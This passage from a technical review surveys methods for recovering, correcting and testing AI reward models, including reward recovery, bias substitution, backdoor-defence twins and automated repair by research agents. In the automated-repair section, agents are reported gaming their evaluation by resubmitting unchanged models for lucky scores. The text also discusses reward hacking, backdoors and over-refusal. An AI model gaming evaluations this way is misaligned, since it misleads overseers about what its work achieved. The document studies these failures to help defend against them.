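Inverse Reward Design assumes that the designer understood the environment for which she wrote the reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, consider what happens if she did not. In their example, one button leads to a safe place and another to an unsafe one, but the designer has confused the two. The agent can earn rewards only for pressing buttons, so any reward that would send it to the safe place if she were right sends it to the unsafe one instead.

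They conclude that there may be no single reward that is right both in the designer's mind and in reality. Their example depends on attaching rewards to the buttons, since a reward for reaching the safe place would work in both worlds. An old reward that is being restored may therefore encode its designer's beliefs about how to get a result as well as the result itself.

Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore try to recover where the designer expected the agent to go and not to go. They first work out how an agent that followed the reward perfectly would behave in the world as the designer imagined it. Places such an agent would never visit may be forbidden, and places it would always visit may be goals. The method then looks for a policy that respects all of these possible expectations in the real world. If it can't find one, it queries the designer about the places that cause the conflict.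 For example, if the route the designer imagined is blocked and the only other route goes through the kitchen, the query is whether the robot must avoid the kitchen.

On simulated grids of 9 to 144 squares, the method needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average. A simplified version of Inverse Reward Design asked no questions and violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The simplified version skipped the step that calculates which rewards are likely, so this isn't a fair test of the original Inverse Reward Design. The new method also had access to the designer's exact beliefs and to perfect answers, which developers restoring an old reward model may not have. Still, the results suggest that asking the original designers a few well-chosen questions could be worthwhile.

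### When only a trained policy survives

A policy retains information about the reward used to train it. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) recover that reward by comparing a trained policy with the same model before reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained policy and several (four by default) from the earlier model. They then train a new reward model to give the trained policy's answer the highest score.

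This works because the formula for the optimal policy can be turned around:

R(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

Answers that became more common during training must have had higher rewards than those that became rarer. In the confident-answer example, training on R-hat at β = 0.1 raised the share of confident, wrong answers from 50% to 73% and reduced the share of hesitant, partly right ones from 50% to 27%. The formula gives the wrong answer a lead of 0.1 × log(0.73 / 0.27), or about 0.1 points, which matches its lead under R-hat. Under R-S, the wrong answer is 0.4 points behind. The method recovers the reward that shaped the policy, including its faults, so developers would need a policy from before the divergence to recover the earlier specification.

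Beigi and colleagues tested the method on policies based on Llama-2-7B and trained with five known reward models. The recovered scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the originals, and the two rewards ranked 84–88% of pairs the same way. When the researchers trained new policies on the recovered rewards, GPT-4 preferred their answers to those of the original policies 46–49% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

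These are good results for a method that uses only the policies' answers. But a recovered reward that disagrees with the original on about one pair in seven could easily lose a rare but important rule, or gain a new bias. Developers might use the recovered reward to find cases where the current reward model has changed, then ask people to judge those cases.

The method can also break a recovered reward into features, such as repetition or unnecessary caveats, and penalise the harmful ones. In one test, this reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. Identifying the harmful features took about 100 to 500 examples of known bad behaviour, which developers do not have if the divergence is hidden.

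### Preferences and mistakes

Even if developers perfectly recover the reward behind a set of choices, they still don't know whether it reflects what people wanted or the mistakes those people made. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never show which. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

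Imagine a labeller who always picks the more confident answer.

| What the labeller values | How the labeller chooses |
|---|---|
| Confident answers | Picks the answer they value most |
| Hesitant answers | Picks the answer they value least |
| Nothing in particular | Picks confident answers out of habit |
| Accurate answers | Mistakes confidence for accuracy |

All four explanations predict the same choices, so watching the labeller for longer would not distinguish them. New environments can resolve some of the ambiguities described earlier, but not this one, because the argument already assumes we know how the labeller would behave in every situation.

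Simplicity can't distinguish what people want from the exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any complete explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The first three explanations in the table add almost nothing to that, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The fourth is longer because it also has to describe how tone misleads the labeller, and by how much. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little length, so an explanation and its reverse are about equally simple.

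These results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. The further claim that sensible explanations are more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture. The argument for it is that human biases are detailed and that people often disagree about what is rational.

This argument affects each kind of surviving evidence differently. With IR³, the planner is the training procedure, which developers can know, so they can recover the reward that shaped the policy, but they still can't tell whether the labels behind it were mistaken. Inverse Reward Design avoids the problem by assuming designers choose well for the cases they have in mind. Inverse Constitutional AI relies on a language model to pick out plausible reasons.

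Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of what they call normative assumptions, combined with enough data, would solve the problem. These assumptions go beyond simplicity, and people must share some of them, since they often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes. The results of Hong and colleagues described earlier offer some support. They show that under certain conditions a slightly wrong model of a person causes only a small error in the inferred reward, although someone still has to supply a model that is roughly right.

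A written specification can supply such an assumption directly. For example, "Prefer accurate answers whatever their tone" implies that a labeller who chose a wrong answer for its confidence made a mistake. Writing is also behaviour, so we still have to assume that the authors usually meant what they wrote, but this is much easier to defend than assuming that every labeller chose correctly.

### Should the old specification be binding?

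Even a perfectly preserved specification leaves developers to decide whether to follow it exactly or treat it as evidence of what its authors wanted.

The best argument for following the earlier specification exactly is that people agreed to its text and can check whether a model complies with it. Once developers try to restore what its writers intended instead, they can defend almost any divergence. They could excuse a bonus for confidence, for example, by claiming that the writers would have liked decisive answers. Inferring intentions also depends on assumptions that may be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic errors by designers to future work, but a shared bias would cause exactly this kind of error. If developers use a language model to infer the intentions, it may have the same bias as the reward model they are trying to repair. If the old text is wrong, developers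 can amend it openly and leave a record of the change.

However, no author can anticipate every case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a written reward is only an observation about the intended one and should be interpreted in the context of its design. The designer who left lava out of her reward did not mean to let the robot drive through it. Mechergui and Sreedharan's button example is a stronger case, because the designer considered the situation but had a false belief about it, so following her instructions exactly would produce the result she was trying to prevent.

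The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Inverse Reward Design assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour in the environment its designer considered, and its uncertainty mainly concerns new situations. Developers could reasonably treat the specification as binding in cases its authors clearly had in mind and as evidence in other cases, and ask the authors when the evidence is unclear.

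In other cases, the authors considered the question but seem to have got it wrong. Suppose they gave confident answers an extra half point because they believed confident writers were usually right, and later research shows otherwise. It would be safer to restore the half point first and then remove it in a separate, documented amendment, without using the model in the meantime if the error could do harm. If developers made both changes at once, they could not tell whether a remaining preference for confidence came from a failed restoration or a failed amendment.

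## How would anyone know that the restoration had worked?

After correcting a reward model, developers would normally test it again to check that the unwanted preference has gone. The model can pass this test even if the correction has made the trained policy worse. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Lamparth and colleagues, explains that if a reward model stops favouring long answers, the policy trained on it may exploit a confident tone instead.

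### What correcting one feature can do

Lamparth and colleagues begin by measuring how much R-hat relies on each feature of an answer. They fit its scores on the audit cases with a weighted sum, such as

R-hat ≈ g₁ · length + g₂ · confidence + g₃ · accuracy

A single-feature correction is any change to the reward model that brings one of these weights closer to zero. The simplest one subtracts the estimated bonus:

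corrected R-hat = R-hat − g₁ · length

If developers repeat the fit on the same cases, the weight on length is exactly zero and the other weights are the same as before. So the corrected model always passes an audit of length on those cases, regardless of how it affects a policy trained on it. Like the regression in SEAL, the fit works only if the features vary separately.

The real effect of a correction is the difference between two policies trained from the same reference policy, one on the original R-hat and one on the corrected version. Whether the correction worked depends on how the average specified reward changes and whether any unwanted feature besides the corrected one also changes.

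| Specified reward | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

The right-hand column includes changes in either direction, so a correction for length that also made the policy less overconfident would count as a contaminated success. That seems too strict for restoration, where developers would welcome such a change.

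Overcorrection can happen because the correction was too strong, which developers can check by applying only part of it. If some fraction of the correction raises the specified reward, they should use that fraction. If none does, removing even a little of the feature lowers that reward.

The choice of audit cases can also change the outcome. In one simulation, extra length lowered R-hat's score for very short answers and raised it for answers of average length. The reward model and reference policy were held fixed while the audit answers varied. When the audit answers were short, the fit estimated a penalty for length, and removing it raised the true reward by 0.14. When they were of average length, the fit estimated a bonus, and removing it lowered the true reward by 0.10.

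### Why audit scores cannot settle it

Suppose the specification rewards only accuracy, while R-hat = accuracy + 0.5 · length + 0.5 · confidence. Each feature is measured in standard deviations from its average, and the reference policy's answers follow a bell curve. Developers remove the length bonus and train at β = 0.5. The formula for the optimal policy then gives a simple rule:

change in a feature's average = −(0.5 / β) · its correlation with length

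Since 0.5 / β is 1, each feature's average changes by the negative of its correlation with length. Average length always falls by 1, but the other changes depend on the reference policy.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
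| −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

In harmful substitution, the reference policy's longer answers tend to be more hesitant and more accurate, so the length bonus had been favouring hesitant, accurate answers by accident. Without the bonus, the policy writes answers that are shorter, more confident and less accurate.

Suppose developers test the correction on a fixed set of audit cases, and they know the features, original score, corrected score and true reward of every case. None of these depends on the reference policy, so they are the same in all four rows of the table. Any test result calculated from them is therefore the same too, even though the correction succeeds in one row and does harm in another.

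Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can always distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if developers know the true reward of every audit case. The result applies to ranking accuracy, win rates and the headline scores of standard reward model benchmarks. It resembles the error-regret mismatch described earlier, but concerns the effect of a correction rather than the size of an error.

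The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not how common they are. It also assumes that the audit cases don't come from the reference policy. If developers audited the reference policy's own answers, they could see the correlations in the table and, knowing the true rewards, predict the outcome. But this prediction would be unreliable when rare answers matter, as with the invented sources in the earlier example, because it would depend on the few such answers in the sample.

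Metrics based only on rankings also miss changes in the spread of the reward model's scores, which a correction usually alters. If the three features are uncorrelated on the audit cases, removing the length bonus reduces the standard deviation of R-hat from 1.22 to 1.12. This has the same effect as keeping the corrected model's scores at the original spread and raising β by about 10%. Some of the change in the policy may therefore come from weaker training pressure. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread before and after a correction.

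### A test that works if the true reward is known

A second theorem shows that developers can always identify the outcome if they measure the true reward and every unwanted feature on the answers of both trained policies. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes.

This test is hard to apply to restoration because it requires knowing the change in specified reward. Unless developers can calculate that reward, someone has to judge the policies' answers, and the divergence may be hidden because the judges miss it.

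Judges who share the error can make a perfect restoration look like a failure. In the confident-answer example, training on R-S instead of R-hat at β = 0.1 raises the average specified reward from 0.11 to 0.39. Labellers who share R-hat's bias toward confidence would value the answers at 0.47 before the change and 0.40 after, so they would report an overcorrection.

Developers can still measure features such as length and tone without knowing R-S. If another unwanted feature has changed, the correction was either a contaminated success or a substitution. If none has, the correction could have been a success or an overcorrection, or it could have had no effect. These measurements can show that a feature has changed, but not whether the policy has improved.

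Small effects also take many answers to detect. If about half of each policy's answers are accurate, a 15-point change in accuracy exceeds the 95% margin of error with about 85 answers from each policy, but a one-point change needs about 19,000.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest treating any change within the margin of error as no change. This is practical, but it makes a small study more likely to find no substitution. With 100 answers from each policy, the margin for a feature that appears in about half of them is 14 percentage points, so a real rise of 10 points would usually go unnoticed. Developers should decide in advance the smallest change they need to detect.

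### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether substitution happens in ordinary training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on the scores of a reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, and subtracted a penalty for length:

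reward = reward model's score − λ · tokens / 100

They tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each. At λ = 8, an answer gains 2.7 points by being 34 tokens shorter.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
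| Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, did not change. Training without the penalty did not change stated confidence or TriviaQA accuracy from the original model's levels, so the penalty must have caused the changes seen when it was included.

The researchers classify this as harmful substitution. Their explanation is plausible, because penalising length discourages hedging, and reward models tend to favour confident answers. But shorter answers leave a model less room to reason, which could lower its accuracy even if it had not learned to exploit confidence. The experiment covers only one policy model and one reward model.

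Developers who checked only length, sycophancy and MMLU would have missed the harm. They would have seen shorter answers and no side effects, since the penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to users who disagreed with it.

The sycophancy result is slightly surprising because the researchers had found a link between length and sycophancy elsewhere. They collected 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were 125 characters shorter on average. A length penalty could favour such answers, but the training experiment shows that penalising length doesn't necessarily make a model more sycophantic.

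Repeated corrections could make matters worse. Developers who noticed the overconfidence might penalise it next, and so move the problem to a feature they don't measure.

### Published corrections under the same test

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published methods for removing a reward model's preference for longer answers. Huang and colleagues' method estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the trend. Fein and colleagues' method removes a direction associated with length from the model's internal representation. Lamparth and colleagues applied both methods to five reward models and used each model to pick the best of several answers.

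On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts, the method from Huang and colleagues reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But that figure pools answers to different prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now preferred shorter ones, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original relationship with length.

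A small example shows how this can happen.

| Prompt | Length in words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2.0 |
| A | 200 | 1.0 |
| B | 300 | 2.5 |
| B | 400 | 1.5 |

Across all four answers, the correlation between length and score is zero. But for each prompt, the shorter answer scores one point higher and would always win. Policy training and best-of-N both compare answers to the same prompt, so the pooled correlation is the wrong one to check.

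The effect on quality was mixed. Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval fell below their starting level in two of the re-tests and rose in two others. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points in one re-test on school maths problems. The correction by Fein and colleagues did better, raising the measured true reward for four of the five reward models.

The researchers then surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases.

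| Evidence about the corrected reward | Works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting, including the re-tests | 5 |
| True reward rose for the trained policy, but nobody reported all the other features needed | 12 |
| Nobody measured the change in true reward for a trained policy | 13 |

None of the reports on the 30 corrections gave enough evidence to establish a success without substitution, and none included a measurement of how confident the trained policy became. Many of the corrections may still have worked, but developers who choose one for a restoration will have to run the missing tests themselves. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two reference policies from different model families, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy at a minimum.

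### Comparing the repaired model with an uncorrupted twin

A repair can also change a model in ways unrelated to the original fault. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, measure this for backdoor defences on image classifiers. They train a twin of the corrupted model with the same data, settings and random seed, but replace nearly all the corrupted examples with their originals. They then apply the same defence to both models. Any accuracy the twin loses is damage the defence does to a healthy model.

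This loss of accuracy varies widely. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to remove one common type of backdoor, its accuracy fell by 2.10 points, but the same treatment lowered the twin's accuracy by only 0.13. Another defence, called I-BAU, lowered the twin's accuracy by 5.70 points, more than it lowered the corrupted model's.

The corrupted models started about 2 points less accurate than their twins, so the gap between the two losses does not reflect only the removal of the backdoor. Xu and colleagues show that a difference in starting accuracy can affect the result in either direction. They therefore report the gap alongside both losses, but do not attribute any particular share of it to the removal.

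The twin can also reveal a false improvement. Several defences against one backdoor appeared to make the corrupted model more accurate, but they also raised the twin's accuracy, by 1.84 points on average. The cause was a mistake in the training settings of BackdoorBench, a widely used set of backdoor tests. The learning rate was supposed to drop after a certain number of rounds, but training ended before that point. The defences were completing the unfinished training. Once the researchers corrected the schedule, the same defences lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.78 points.

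A repaired reward model could show the same kind of false gain. If its accuracy rises after fine-tuning on trusted labels, developers should give an unaffected model the same fine-tuning. If that model improves just as much, the gain isn't evidence that the repair removed anything.

Whether an unaffected model exists depends on how the divergence arose. This is an inference, because Xu and colleagues did not study reward models.

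| Source of the divergence | Could developers make a twin? |
|---|---|
| A bias that researchers planted for an experiment | Yes, by leaving it out |
| A known batch of altered labels | Yes, if the original labels survive |
| A reward signal or dataset added on a known date | Roughly, by training without the addition |
| A comparison missing from the original data | No, because a model trained on the same data has the same gap |
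| An unknown cause | No, because nobody knows what to leave out |

Developers who can make a good twin may not need the repair, since they could use the twin instead. The twin is mainly useful for testing a repair method on planted biases before anyone relies on the method to fix a hidden one.

Xu and colleagues replace the twin with a separate clean model trained with the same design and settings, which does not require knowing which examples were corrupt. For defences that give similar results across random seeds, the average error was 0.12 to 0.68 points. Developers would still need clean training data and a test showing that the substitute is clean. Xu and colleagues reject any twin whose backdoor works more than 5% of the time, but developers have no equivalent test for a hidden divergence.

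Clean reward models also differ from one another. Suppose two of them, trained with different seeds, disagree on 12% of pairs, and the restored model disagrees with each of them on 13%. The extra disagreement looks like ordinary variation between seeds, but a harmful preference that affects 1% of pairs could also account for it. Developers would have to examine the pairs on which the models disagree, and then check how policies trained on each model behave.

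### Automated repair of known failures

AI systems can now run much of this cycle of correction and testing. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had research agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures, including sycophancy and deception, in small language models. The agents proposed training methods, ran them and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours per failure. They repaired policies rather than reward models, but the same question about side effects applies.

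The agents tried to raise a score based on three to five benchmarks for the chosen failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n results. A method that closes 40% of the gap on all three of its benchmarks scores 40%, while one that closes 60% on two and nothing on the third scores zero.

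Testing on several benchmarks encourages broad repairs, which a single benchmark may not. When agents worked on a single test of prompt injection, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, the method closed 2.0% of the gap in one and widened the gap by 11.9% in the other.

When the agents had several benchmarks, the best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen. But the researchers chose these unseen benchmarks to test the same failure in a new setting, and the follow-up audits with Petri also tested for the same failure in new settings. Success on these tests shows that a repair generalises, but it doesn't show that the repair leaves other behaviour unchanged.

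The main experiments checked for side effects only in mathematics, academic knowledge and the ability to follow instructions. The researchers rejected a method only if its score on one of these was clearly lower than the original model's. Following instructions got worse in all ten selected repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. All ten passed because the test could detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. If the repairs had no real effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times. Several results share a starting model, so they aren't fully independent, but the pattern still suggests that the repairs weaken the ability to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues accept that their check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged.

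Their further experiments, on two larger models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, come closer to the test that Lamparth and colleagues recommend. The agents worked on ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, and an automated audit scored each new version of the model in 548 conversations. The researchers rejected versions that became significantly worse on any of the ten, refused more harmless requests, or showed more awareness of being tested.

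Extra refusals were by far the most common problem. On the smaller of the two models, the best accepted version scored 21.6 and the best rejected version scored 48.0. The rejected version was safer on nine of the ten behaviours, but it also refused more harmless requests. The agents would have chosen it without the check on refusals, which revealed something close to a substitution of unhelpfulness for harm.

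The winning version may have made a smaller trade of the same kind. Its average rating for unnecessary refusals was 1.047 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.011 for the original model, and it only just passed the check. When agents submit hundreds of versions, the winner is likely to have benefited from a lucky measurement.

The agents sometimes sought such luck. The researchers flagged 39 of the study's 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a better score. A failed repair with a 5% chance of passing a noisy test has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 tries. Developers should therefore test the chosen model once more on new cases that were not used to choose it.

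None of this helps with a divergence that nobody has identified. Chen and colleagues note that without a benchmark for a failure, the agents have nothing to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) also warns that automated research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident in a model that was still misaligned. This could happen in a restoration if the agents that repair the reward model also choose which features to test.

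### What developers could certify

Even a thorough test covers only the features on its list. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that developers who measure many features on the answers of trained policies can certify only "no substitution within the measured panel". Canonicalisation offers a guarantee based on a proof about the repair method instead of tests of the result, but few reward models are likely to meet its conditions.

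For the confident-answer example, an honest certificate might state that developers trained policies from two reference policies at β = 0.5 and β = 0.1, and that length changed by less than 2% and sycophancy and refusal rates each changed by less than two percentage points. It would also report the change in accuracy and how the judges checked it without relying on tone. If the corrected policy had started inventing sources, the certificate could still be true in every detail, because nobody had put sources on the list and the judges might not have looked them up.

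What the certificate can claim about improvement depends on the specification.

| What developers have | What they could certify |
|---|---|
| A hand-written reward they can calculate for every answer | Specified reward rose, and no measured feature changed by more than the stated margin |
| Judges who can check answers independently | The same, within the judges' error rate |
| Judges who may share the reward model's bias | No measured feature changed by more than the stated margin |
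| Only the audit cases | The corrected feature no longer affects scores on those cases |

When the divergence is hidden, developers should choose as broad a range of features as they can. They can find some by auditing the old and new policies, and people who don't know what the correction was meant to change may notice others. Developers also need to repeat the test whenever they change the reference policy, because a corrected reward model that succeeds with one reference policy can do harm with another.
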